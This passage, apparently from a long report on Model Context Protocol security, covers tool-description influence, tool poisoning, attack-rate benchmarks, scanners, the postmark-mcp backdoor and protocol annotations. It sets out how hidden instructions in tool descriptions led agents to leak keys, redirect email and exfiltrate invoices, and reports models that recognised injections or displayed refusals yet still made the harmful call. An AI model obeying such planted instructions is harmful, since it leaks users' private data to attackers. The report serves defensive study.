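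The held-out tasks matter because a description can improve results on the examples used to tune it without helping on others. On these tasks, Anthropic found further gains over "expert" versions of the tools, whether its researchers or Claude had written them. But Claude could change the tools' code as well as their descriptions, so the gains can't be attributed to descriptions alone. A smaller example, from Claude's web search tool, comes closer to isolating the effect of a description. After the tool launched, Anthropic noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse, and corrected this by improving the description.

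In another Anthropic account from 2025, which Willison quotes, engineers are less involved. An agent tries to use a flawed MCP tool, then rewrites the tool's description so that later agents avoid the same failures.

In a study from outside the company, Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini expand defective tool descriptions and tested the results on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of realistic tasks. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but agents also took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about one case in six. Leaving examples out of the expanded descriptions did no measurable harm, and no single way of expanding the descriptions worked best across all models and subjects.

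That last result matters when one model writes tool descriptions for another. In Anthropic's procedure, Claude both revised the tools and used them. If a host's owner later switched to another company's model, the descriptions would still be tuned to Claude, and the owner would have to rerun the held-out tasks. Someone should also check that each description is true, since a higher success rate doesn't establish that.

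### Helping a model choose, and pushing it

Tool descriptions exist to influence a model's choice, so influence is not itself the problem. OpenAI tells developers to "write descriptions for selection". Users need a model that responds to facts about a tool and is hard to sway with anything else.

One call will usually show whether a field takes an email address, as described in the tool's definition. A claim that the tool is better than its rivals is harder to trust, because the model can't check it before choosing and often can't check it afterwards. Suppliers face no penalty for making this claim, and every competitor can make it too.

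OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for tools and other add-ons in its public directory, set roughly this boundary. A tool's description must match its behaviour and mention relevant limitations. It may not disparage other suppliers, try to make the model prefer one plugin over another, or recommend use well beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's directory policy similarly requires narrow, accurate descriptions and forbids attempts to interfere with Claude's use of other tools. Both companies also ban covert instructions in descriptions, which are a more serious abuse than promotional language.

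Overly broad descriptions are the hardest problem to police because every word in them can be true. A weather service is relevant to planning a trip, but a description that prompts a call whenever anyone mentions travel mostly benefits the supplier. A reviewer has to decide how often a typical user would want that call, and reasonable reviewers will differ.

Suppliers have reasons to steer models toward their tools. Under pay-per-request pricing, a supplier earns more from every call, whereas the user wants a correct answer at low cost and sometimes needs no call at all. Each call also sends the supplier its arguments, such as the user's location or the text of an email. Blankenstein and colleagues warn that a model with a misplaced preference can keep sending people to a slow or unreliable service, and that preferences shared across models could shut equally good competitors out of the market.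 Customers in a shop or on a page of search results can at least see the alternatives, but users don't see the model compare tools.

Directory operators can remove some of the commercial pressure. Anthropic charges nothing for a listing, promises not to recommend one connector over another, and excludes tools that carry sponsored content. OpenAI forbids advertisements in plugins. These rules apply only to tools listed in the directories, so a host that accepts a server from elsewhere has to apply its own.

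### Judging tools by their record

Faghih and colleagues argue that models need something more reliable than a tool's own description, and suggest evidence from its past use. A simple count of calls would be poor evidence of quality, because the supplier may have won those calls through clever wording. A record of how often the tool succeeded would be better, but somebody would have to decide what counts as success.

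Models are not yet good enough at spotting bad results to rate tools on their own. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from a web search, a code executor and a subagent. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68% of the time for web search. Some questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer. Ratings from agents like these would be too high for a tool that returns plausible errors.

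User ratings have a related weakness, because a user who asks a question often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. OpenAI still gives them some weight. Plugins with high user satisfaction and proven usefulness may earn better placement in its directory or proactive suggestions. This reflects users' interests better than suppliers' descriptions of their own tools do, though it favours suppliers who already have users.

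Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering the list down to the tools that can do the job and then picking one of them at random. In their tests, this greatly reduced bias and still let the models handle most requests. The method is fair to suppliers but not obviously best for users, who would rather have the faster or more accurate service if the tools differ.

Choosing tools at random could also help show which one works best. If wording and list order no longer determine which tool gets a request, the tools' error rates, costs and delays become comparable, much as in a randomised trial. The host already handles every call, so it could collect these figures and check a sample of answers against independent sources. It could then favour the better tools while still sending some requests to new ones. This would work only if the host's owner were neutral too, which is harder to count on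 when the owner sells its own tools.

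## Poisoned tool descriptions, from the 2025 disclosure to Microsoft's 2026 warning

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition, so that the model reads an attacker's instructions along with the descriptions of its tools. A supplier who words a description to win more calls wants the model to use that tool, but an attacker's instructions can be unrelated to it. They can direct the model to other tools, which may have access to the user's files, mail or accounts.

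The term comes from Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer's *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. They ran two experiments with Cursor, a popular coding agent.

### What the experiments showed

In the first experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to their own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the model read private files on the user's computer and passed their contents to the server along with the numbers. The files included login keys and a list that often holds credentials for other tool servers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded confirmation box did not show the full input, so a user who approved a sum could unknowingly send their keys.

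The tool's function only added numbers, so a reviewer who checked what it computed would have found nothing wrong. In Beurer-Kellner's own account, the model followed the instructions in the text, and the host passed along the model's output without checking it.

The second experiment used two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one. The user asked the agent to email a particular person, and the agent sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not use the malicious server's tool to send the message. The tool's description could redirect the email because the host had put both servers' definitions into the same context. The new recipient appeared in the log only in the arguments of the email call, so the call would look to an investigator like normal use of a trusted tool.

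People might install such a server because it may be harmless at first, according to Beurer-Kellner. A developer publishes a useful tool, people adopt it, and weeks later the description changes. Security researchers often call this a rug pull. The user's approval still stands, even though it was for a different description.

Invariant Labs develops security software for agents, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing the threat, but outside researchers got similar results. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), Xiaofan Li and Xing Gao tested four hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. None validated the definitions it fetched when a server updated. Whether an attack worked depended mainly on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal and followed them anyway. Claude Desktop occasionally blocked a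 call, but sometimes it displayed a refusal and still made the call.

### A finance agent and an approved server

In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published a scenario in which a tool description becomes malicious after a company has approved the server. The team names no affected organisation and gives no number of cases, but says that such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents.

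In the scenario, a finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making custom agents, to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent connects to a database of approved suppliers, to Outlook, and to a third-party server that checks bank details against an outside database. The person responsible for the service reviews the third-party server and approves it for production. Nobody carries out a separate security review. The attack then runs as follows:

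1. A developer pushes an update to the third-party server. The tool's name and the summary that people see stay the same, but the description now contains hidden instructions for the model.
2. The agent picks up the new description automatically. In this configuration, a changed description does not trigger a new approval.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent retrieves the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarises them and attaches the summary to its call to the third-party server.
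4. The server returns a plausible "validated" result and passes the invoice summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a clean answer, and the default settings may produce no alert.

Microsoft does not say whether the developer is dishonest or someone has taken over the developer's account. The difference matters little to the finance team, because it trusted whoever could edit that description.

### Why each check passes

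Each check in this scenario gives the correct result for what it tests. The third-party server is on the approved list. The agent queries the database with the analyst's permissions, which include reading invoices. The outgoing call goes to a server that is supposed to receive calls from this agent, and the response looks normal.

The problem only appears when someone looks at the steps together. A question about one supplier should not cause thirty invoices to leave the company. The database has no information about where its results will go next, and the list of approved servers restricts where the agent can send data, but not what it sends. The agent has become a confused deputy, acting for whoever edited the description.

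In a comment on the 2025 disclosure, Willison described private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out as a "toxic combination". The finance agent had private data and a way to send it out from the start, and the update added the untrusted instructions.

Some of Microsoft's recommended controls cover more than one step. Data loss prevention software can inspect a call's parameters and block sensitive content, and a monitoring system can combine the tool server's logs with the agent's. Human approval would help if the approval dialog showed the attached invoices, which Cursor's dialog would not have done in 2025. The host could also reject the call if the input schema it originally approved had no field that could hold invoice data.

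Microsoft also suggests an alert when an agent starts contacting a new external address. That alert would probably miss this attack, because the agent contacts only the approved server, which then forwards the data.

### Reviewing a description like a system prompt

Microsoft advises companies to "treat tool descriptions as system prompts", the standing instructions that an application's operator gives to the model. A host that automatically accepts new descriptions gives the tool's supplier something close to the power to rewrite the system prompt, which few companies would grant.

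Microsoft asks for a documented owner for each third-party server, a security review that reads the descriptions as well as the tool names, and a review of every later change on critical agents. For the finance team, this would mean roughly the following:

1. The reviewer approves the exact definition that the model will read, and the host stores a copy.
2. Each time the host fetches the definitions, it compares them with the stored copy. If a definition has changed, the host withholds the tool until the server's owner has arranged a review.
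3. The reviewer reads the change as an instruction to this particular agent, with all its other tools in mind. A sentence that would be harmless in an agent with one tool may not be harmless in an agent that can also read invoices.

The comparison in the second step takes little computation, because a program can store a short fingerprint of each definition and check whether it still matches. But *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that none made this comparison or checked the content of descriptions.

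The larger burden is the reviewer's time, because harmless changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that developers later modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample and withdrew another 22.1%. If a company treated every change as an attack, its reviewers would soon stop reading the alerts.

Public records offer limited help in deciding which changes deserve attention. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, analysed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases, the server's remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. But these figures cover only what servers advertise about themselves in the registry, which holds no tool definitions, so a company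 that wants to know whether a tool description has changed has to keep its own copy.

It should also compare every tool, including those that have never changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that choosing which servers to re-audit based on their past changes leaves too many stale descriptions unchecked.

Comparing a tool's description with the approved version can't catch a description that was already harmful when someone approved it, or a server that starts misusing data while its description stays the same. Version pinning and signing also can't catch a description that was harmful from the start, because they only establish which text someone accepted.

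People should review a tool description as carefully as a system prompt, but the model should not give it the same authority. The finance team would not want its agent to obey a supplier as it obeys the team. Beurer-Kellner recommends treating descriptions as potentially hostile input, which is compatible with Microsoft's advice if Beurer-Kellner's applies to the model and Microsoft's to human review.

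### The 2025 baseline

Two large studies have measured how often models follow poisoned definitions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Language models drafted its 1,348 test cases, and the researchers checked each one by hand. In each case, the model's prompt included a server's genuine tools and one poisoned tool, and a user made an ordinary request. The researchers recorded the tool calls the model wrote and counted an attack as successful if the model called a genuine tool in a way that carried out the attacker's instruction.

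They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and the average success rate across all settings was 36.5%. Reasoning raised the rate for all four Qwen models tested both ways. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 23.7% to 58.5%.

Models rarely recognised the attack and refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failed attack because it would be easier to notice, but it might still worry a user.

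### The 2026 study across frameworks

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested whether the framework makes a difference and whether attacks cause real actions. On 22–24 July 2026, they ran all 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 12 set-ups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's interface used directly) and 45 attack scenarios.

In each run, the agent connected to a legitimate server with five working tools and to a malicious server. The researchers planted a secret in a folder the agent could read and set up a decoy web server to stand in for the attacker's. The user's request was harmless. A run counted as vulnerable if the agent sent a call that served the attack, or if the decoy received a request.

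This happened in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. Repeating the full set of runs gave almost the same total. In 255 runs, or 2.8% of the 9,215, the secret reached the decoy. In 487 more, the agent contacted the decoy without delivering the secret. In the remaining vulnerable runs, the agent sent a call or read a planted file, but the decoy recorded nothing. Most of these calls went to tools on the malicious server, which logged them and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, so 2.8% probably underestimates how often data would leak.

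The frameworks made little difference on average. Nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, but only because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 runs before the model was involved. Without those runs, its rate would be 25.0%. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its executor rarely completed the calls the attacks needed. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating this as a deliberate protection. A developer who switched frameworks for safety might lose it in a later version.

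The differences between models were far larger. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5, 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. The Fable 5 figure excludes runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the response. Counting all of those runs as vulnerable would raise it to 13.5%, but that is a harsh way to score refusals.

Explicit refusals had become common in at least one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which refused in 223 of its 530 runs and cited the poisoned description. But Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as prompt injection in four of its ten vulnerable runs and then made the call anyway. A monitor checking the model's text for such warnings would have found them, but only the host could have stopped the call.

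Newer models were not always safer. Attacks worked on Mistral Large 3 about twice as often as on Mistral Large 2, so the company's training choices probably matter more than a model's age or size.

### Why the two rates can't be compared

Over the year, the worst result for any model fell from 72.8% to 49.7%, and the average over all models fell from 36.5% to 22.9%. Comparing 72.8% with 22.9% overstates the change because the first figure is a worst result and the second is an average.

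Even these pairs are not really comparable. Wang and colleagues counted calls that a model wrote but did not execute them, and they excluded calls to the poisoned tool. Shaikh and Montaruli counted calls that the agent sent, including calls to the malicious server's tools. Some of their scenarios used channels other than tool definitions, such as tool results.

Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in the first study and 3.6% in the second. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, but a gap this large suggests that the design of the test strongly affects the result. One possible explanation is that the model seldom used tools successfully in the second study, which would make it look resistant to attacks that need a tool call. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their results don't rule this out.

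They also point out that their scenarios come from published techniques, which some models may have seen in training. The best models' low rates may therefore understate the risk from unpublished attacks.

### How common is it outside the laboratory?

Both studies put an attack into every run, so their rates, such as 22.9%, measure how often an attack works when it is present, not how often users encounter tool poisoning. A company's risk also depends on how many of the servers it uses are hostile and what its other controls would stop.

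The largest search for poisoned descriptions found very few. In mid-2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries. They could extract tools from about 31,000 of the listings, some of them duplicates, and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. In five cases the developer, apparently meaning no harm, had used the description to instruct the model to call another tool, which can go wrong when two servers use the same tool name. Li and Gao describe none of the 18 as a real attack. Their search relied on lists of suspicious words, though, and would have missed subtler text and anything added later.

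*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a higher rate, 5.5%, from an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues. But according to *AgentBound* (2025), the researchers ran the scanner behind that figure on only 73 servers, so the 5.5% represents about four servers flagged by one scanner.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) lists 47 of 414 live servers, or 11%, under tool poisoning. But the category is broad and includes servers whose tool definitions changed between two requests without notice. Many developers make such changes for innocent reasons.

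Microsoft's remark about attacks on enterprise agents is better evidence that tool poisoning is being used outside research settings, but it includes no count, so it is of little use for estimating frequency. Public registries are also of little use for assessing the private servers that many companies use. The published evidence is consistent with an attack that is still rare but works often enough, on many models, to be worth defending against.

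### What text scanners miss and what they flag

Shaikh and Montaruli used the checks they recommend to framework developers to build a text scanner, which flags tool descriptions that appear to contain instructions for the model. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. Some of the 25 it missed did not use the description at all, so it could not have caught them. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers (7.2%).

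Six of those nine false alarms were descriptions that referred the model to another tool from the same server. Such references are often good documentation, since the other tool may suit the task better. But the five careless developers in Li and Gao's search also wrote them, and an attacker may too. The text the scanner checks is similar in all three cases, so to tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know what the other tool does and whether the user would want the model to call it.

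With a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, the scanner's false alarms would far outnumber its real detections in a large registry where poisoning is rare. If 100 of 100,000 descriptions were poisoned and the scanner caught 44% of them, as it did with the scenarios, it would correctly flag 44 descriptions and wrongly flag about 7,200. Only about one alert in 160 would be real, and 56 poisoned descriptions would get through.

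Other scanners face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several on skill files, written instructions that people install to teach an agent a task. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious files but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. When a language model was added to judge the text, the scanner caught only 68 of the malicious files and flagged 40 of the harmless ones. In *MalTool* (2026), a broader study of malicious tools, two of the researchers inspected 200 real-world tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

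Detectors trained on examples may do better than fixed rules. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that trained classifiers were very good at recognising malicious descriptions, but had to weigh the whole description because no single feature of the text was enough to identify them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 sessions, using only its pattern rules, and concluded that it was no substitute for a trained detector. However, results on a fixed set of examples don't show how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it.

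False alarms matter less when the scanner has only a few texts to read. The finance team has three connections, so a scanner that ran whenever one of their descriptions changed would produce few alerts, and a person could read the edits behind each alert in minutes. The reviewer should read the edits even when the scanner finds nothing, because it missed more than half of the scenarios in the 2026 test.

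## The postmark-mcp package and the checking of tool suppliers

None of the 18 suspicious servers that Li and Gao found in 2025 looked like a real attack. That September, researchers did find a tool server that was stealing its users' email, but its tool definitions contained nothing malicious.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, put an MCP server on GitHub so that AI agents could send mail through the service. An outside developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The early releases worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of outgoing mail to another address. Koi, the security company that exposed the theft, linked that address to the developer and called the package the first malicious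 MCP server found in real use.

Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. A developer who looked for the server there would have found the copy and no official version to compare it with.

### Ten days on npm

According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the first release appeared on 15 September and the last known one, version 1.0.18, on 17 September. The fifteen clean releases therefore took about two days, which doesn't support Koi's description of a tool that people had relied on for a long time before it became malicious. Users probably trusted the familiar name, and perhaps the developer's public profile, which showed a working engineer with legitimate projects.

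Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then read the code. They asked the developer for an explanation and got no reply, but the developer had deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Installed copies kept working. Koi sells this kind of scanning, but its main finding is easy to check because Snyk published the code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

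The size of the theft is much less certain. The Hacker News (2025) reported total downloads, while Koi reported weekly downloads and estimated the rest from them.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads in total | Count reported by The Hacker News |
| 1,500 downloads a week | Count reported by Koi |
| 20% in active use | Koi's assumption |
| About 300 organisations | 20% of 1,500, with each download treated as a separate organisation |
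| 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day | 300 organisations, each assumed to send 10 to 50 |

One company may download a package many times, and some of the downloads were clean versions. Koi made clear that it was guessing, but PowerDMARC, an email security company, later presented the daily figure as fact. Neither Koi nor Postmark published a count of victims.

### A correct call with a hidden copy

The code that Snyk published shows what happened when an agent sent a message:

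1. The model read the definition of the `sendEmail` tool, which had eight fields, including the recipient, subject and text. There was no field for blind copies.
2. The model wrote a correct call, and the host passed it to the server.
3. The server added the extra recipient and sent the request to Postmark, which delivered both copies.
4. The server returned a success message with the intended recipient and the subject, but not the extra address.

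The arguments of the postmark-mcp call were exactly what the user wanted, whereas in Invariant Labs' email experiment they included the attacker's address, which a careful user might have noticed. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have made that same postmark-mcp call, so better training against prompt injection would not have helped. Snyk classes the postmark-mcp attack as a backdoor in code rather than an attack through prompts or the model's context.

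(Koi's statement that the package copied every email is slightly too broad. In version 1.0.18, the separate tool for sending mail from a template did not add the extra recipient.)

### Who could have noticed

Someone who read the tool definitions would have seen nothing wrong, before or after the update. The `sendEmail` tool had no description, only a name and a short note on each field. Snyk found no notable change between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 except the line that added the copy. Version 1.0.18 also reported its version to the host as 1.0.0, so the host's records might not have shown the update.

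Reading the code would have revealed the theft, since the developer had not tried to disguise the line. But the reader had to open the package from npm. Anyone who looked up the project on GitHub would have found Postmark's genuine, clean code. In *postmark-mcp*, its scan of version 1.0.9, the security company ReversingLabs flagged components with no declared source code repository. That was a reason to look closer, though many harmless packages probably don't declare one either.

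Herkos' *The malicious server*, part of the documentation for an MCP security tool, explains that a monitor between the host and the server would see only the legitimate recipient, subject and body. A monitor on the server's outbound traffic would see it contact Postmark, as an email tool should. Zealynx, another security company, argues that allowing the server to contact only Postmark would have blocked the theft, but the published code contradicts this, because Postmark's own service delivered the copies. Blocking all of the server's network access would have stopped the theft, but it would also have stopped the tool from sending any mail.

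Mail filters would not have caught the copies either. According to PowerDMARC, the victim's legitimate mail service sent the copies, so they passed SPF and DKIM, two standard checks for forged senders.

The log of sent mail was the best place to look for the extra address, and Postmark, Koi and Snyk all told users to check it. A program that compared the recipients in the log with those in the model's calls could have found the address after the first message.

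### How often descriptions and code disagree

The author of postmark-mcp hid the copying on purpose, but many tools do something other than what their definitions suggest, often because of careless documentation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a tool as inconsistent if:

F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) is not a subset of E(claimed)

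F is what the tool does, and E is the set of its side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The claimed versions come from everything the model can read, including the tool's name and input schema. Under the second condition, a tool fails if it has any side effect that its definition doesn't disclose.

The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool with a description, their program gathered the relevant code and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare the two. On 400 tools that the researchers checked by hand, the model caught only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The program therefore asks both questions and has the model settle any disagreement between the answers.

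The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a hand check found five mismatches among 200 tools that the program had passed. At that rate, the program would have missed about 380 mismatches among the roughly 15,000 tools it passed.

The most common type of mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that included something the code didn't do. About a quarter of cases involved undisclosed side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order without asking. A host's developer might reasonably have left out a confirmation box for that tool, thinking the server already had one.

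Two scanners built for MCP missed most of the hidden data leaks in a test by Shi and colleagues. Of the 40 leaking tools the researchers created, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged five and MCP-Shield flagged one. Bandit, an ordinary security scanner for Python code, flagged 31. The researchers' own program caught all 40, but they had built the examples around their own definition. The program also needs the source code, which a company using someone else's remote server usually doesn't have.

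### What each check of a supplier proves

Most users won't read a tool's code, so they depend on checks of its supplier. The official registry described in Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* ties each server's name to a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher has shown it controls. This doesn't prove that the publisher is honest or is the company the user has in mind. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have registered the copy under a personal GitHub account, though not under Postmark's domain, so the check would have helped only users who knew which name to expect.

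*So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, argues that npm's plans for stronger publisher security would not stop people from installing an unofficial copy. It adds that people could have avoided this attack by using the genuine version from GitHub. Postmark advises against using any package offered under its name that the company's documentation doesn't list.

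Organisations can also restrict developers to the servers in their own registry, using a setting described in GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025). A server's presence in the registry shows that someone approved it, but an administrator who had searched npm for Postmark might well have approved the copy.

Pinning a version means naming the exact release to install instead of accepting the newest. It protects against later updates, so anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the backdoor. But a user who first installed the package on 18 September and pinned version 1.0.18 would have kept the backdoored version. Pinning also delays security fixes, and it has no effect on a remote server, whose operator can change the code without users installing anything. It may not cover the other packages a tool depends on. The file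 Snyk published lists five of these for postmark-mcp, all with version ranges that accept newer releases. Developers don't always pin even the tool itself. A sample configuration in SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* names a server package with no version.

Hashes are short fingerprints that show only whether something has changed since someone approved it. Checking them could have revealed the altered description in Microsoft's finance scenario. In the postmark-mcp case, the code changed but the tool definitions didn't, so the definitions' hashes would have matched.

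A hash of the whole package would have changed with version 1.0.16, but also with every harmless release, and there had been more than a dozen of those in two days. A changed hash shows that somebody needs to review the update, and in this case the reviewer would have had very little to read.

A publisher signs a release with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed the release and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the release is harmless, and postmark-mcp's publisher could have validly signed version 1.0.16. Signatures are more useful when an outsider tampers with a genuine supplier's software, as long as the user knows which key belongs to the supplier and nobody has stolen that key. Signed profiles of whole agents have the same limits.

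Zealynx also recommends checking build provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Provenance would have been more useful here than an ordinary signature, because a genuine record for the copied package would not have pointed to Postmark's repository. Someone would still have had to compare the repository in the record with Postmark's.

### The official registry leaves vetting to others

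The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project launched its registry as a preview on 8 September 2025, a week before postmark-mcp appeared on npm. It was still a preview when QVeris, a software vendor, checked on 3 August 2026. The project's April 2026 *Registry Charter* lists general availability of the registry's interface as an idea with no target date.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. Anyone can report a malicious server, and the maintainers can mark it as deleted, but its entry normally remains available through the registry's interface. Marketplaces that have copied the entry have to remove it themselves.

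The registry holds information about servers, not their code, and it leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that use its listings. Tadas Antanavicius, who co-leads the registry's working group, told Socket, a software security company, that code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would have to wait for later versions. This is understandable, since a small volunteer-supported project could hardly review thousands of servers. But if postmark-mcp had been in the registry, scanning it would still have been left to npm, where the malicious version stayed available for about a week until its author deleted it.

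That leaves most of the vetting to marketplaces and companies' private registries. Shi and colleagues want them to require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, reject clear mismatches and show users any side effects. Marketplaces and registries would need to repeat the comparison for every release, because version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have passed.

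## The Model Context Protocol and the dispute over who must enforce safety

The MCP project leaves code scanning to others, and its specification leaves most other safety work to the people who build hosts and tool servers. In specifications of this kind, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. Under the security rules for tools in the Model Context Protocol specification, servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often their tools run and sanitise their outputs. Hosts SHOULD ask users to confirm sensitive operations, validate results and keep logs. The strictest wording therefore applies to servers, which may belong to strangers, while most of the rules for hosts are only recommendations, even though hosts are better placed to protect the user.

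Neither word stops a program from misbehaving. The Model Context Protocol project now requires a matching test before some proposals become final, and it scores its official development kits against the same tests, according to its May 2026 announcement of a draft of the latest version. This should make the kits more consistent, but a developer can still build an unsafe server with a kit that passes every test.

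### Labels that servers give their own tools

A tool annotation is a label, supplied by a tool's server, that describes how the tool behaves. The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol introduced four that describe risk. A year later, the protocol's maintainers published an account of what these labels can and cannot do, including the default a host should assume when a server omits one.

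| Annotation | What it states | Assumed if missing | What a host might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation box |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
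| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A host should assume that an unlabelled tool may delete things, do damage if called twice, and return text from untrusted outside sources. A weather lookup would normally be labelled read-only, but it would still count as open-world because its forecasts come from outside. Depending on the installation, "outside" could mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's own computer.

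The specification calls these labels hints, and hosts MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, questioned their use while reviewing the original proposal. He said the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but otherwise "I wonder how a client makes use of this flag". Basil Hosmer, also in the discussion, argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The specification's rules were a compromise, and they let each host decide how much weight to give a label.

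The defaults strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. Each default is the cautious value, so any other value can only lead the host to be less careful. A host can't safely relax its checks based on an untrusted server's hints, so if it applies the defaults strictly, the four hints don't change its behavior. In practice, many servers have no annotations and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so an honest "destructive" label may still trigger a warning that a host that applies them loosely would have skipped.

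A trusted server can also describe its tools incorrectly. In Shi and colleagues' study, one tool skipped an approval step that its description included. A read-only label could be wrong in the same way.

The protocol also doesn't determine which servers deserve trust. According to the maintainers, most hosts trust any server that someone has installed and make no further distinctions. That trust can persist after the reason for it is gone. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that the security company OX Security examined 5,095 server hostnames from three public registries and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. Some of these were for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the original server.

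### What a hint can do

Hosts most often use annotations to decide when to show a confirmation box. In the maintainers' example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent picks a tool that deletes them, and the host lists the files before the tool runs. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can also base rules on annotations, because it knows who wrote them. For example, it might block open-world tools in any session that has already read private data.

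Few people were using annotations in more ambitious ways by March 2026. No host let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while large companies want more labels than the protocol offers.

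A label can't help a model resist prompt injection, and it can't stop a server that calls itself read-only from deleting files. The maintainers therefore distinguish a hint from a contract, and if a proposed label is useful only when it is true, they want the authorisation system, the transport or the running software to provide the guarantee. A company that needs to be sure a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

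Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The group considering them also planned to discuss whether to label tool results as well as tool definitions. This could matter a good deal for a tool such as a mail search, because a fixed label on the tool has to cover every message it may return, whether from the user's manager or from a stranger.

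### Why risk belongs to the session

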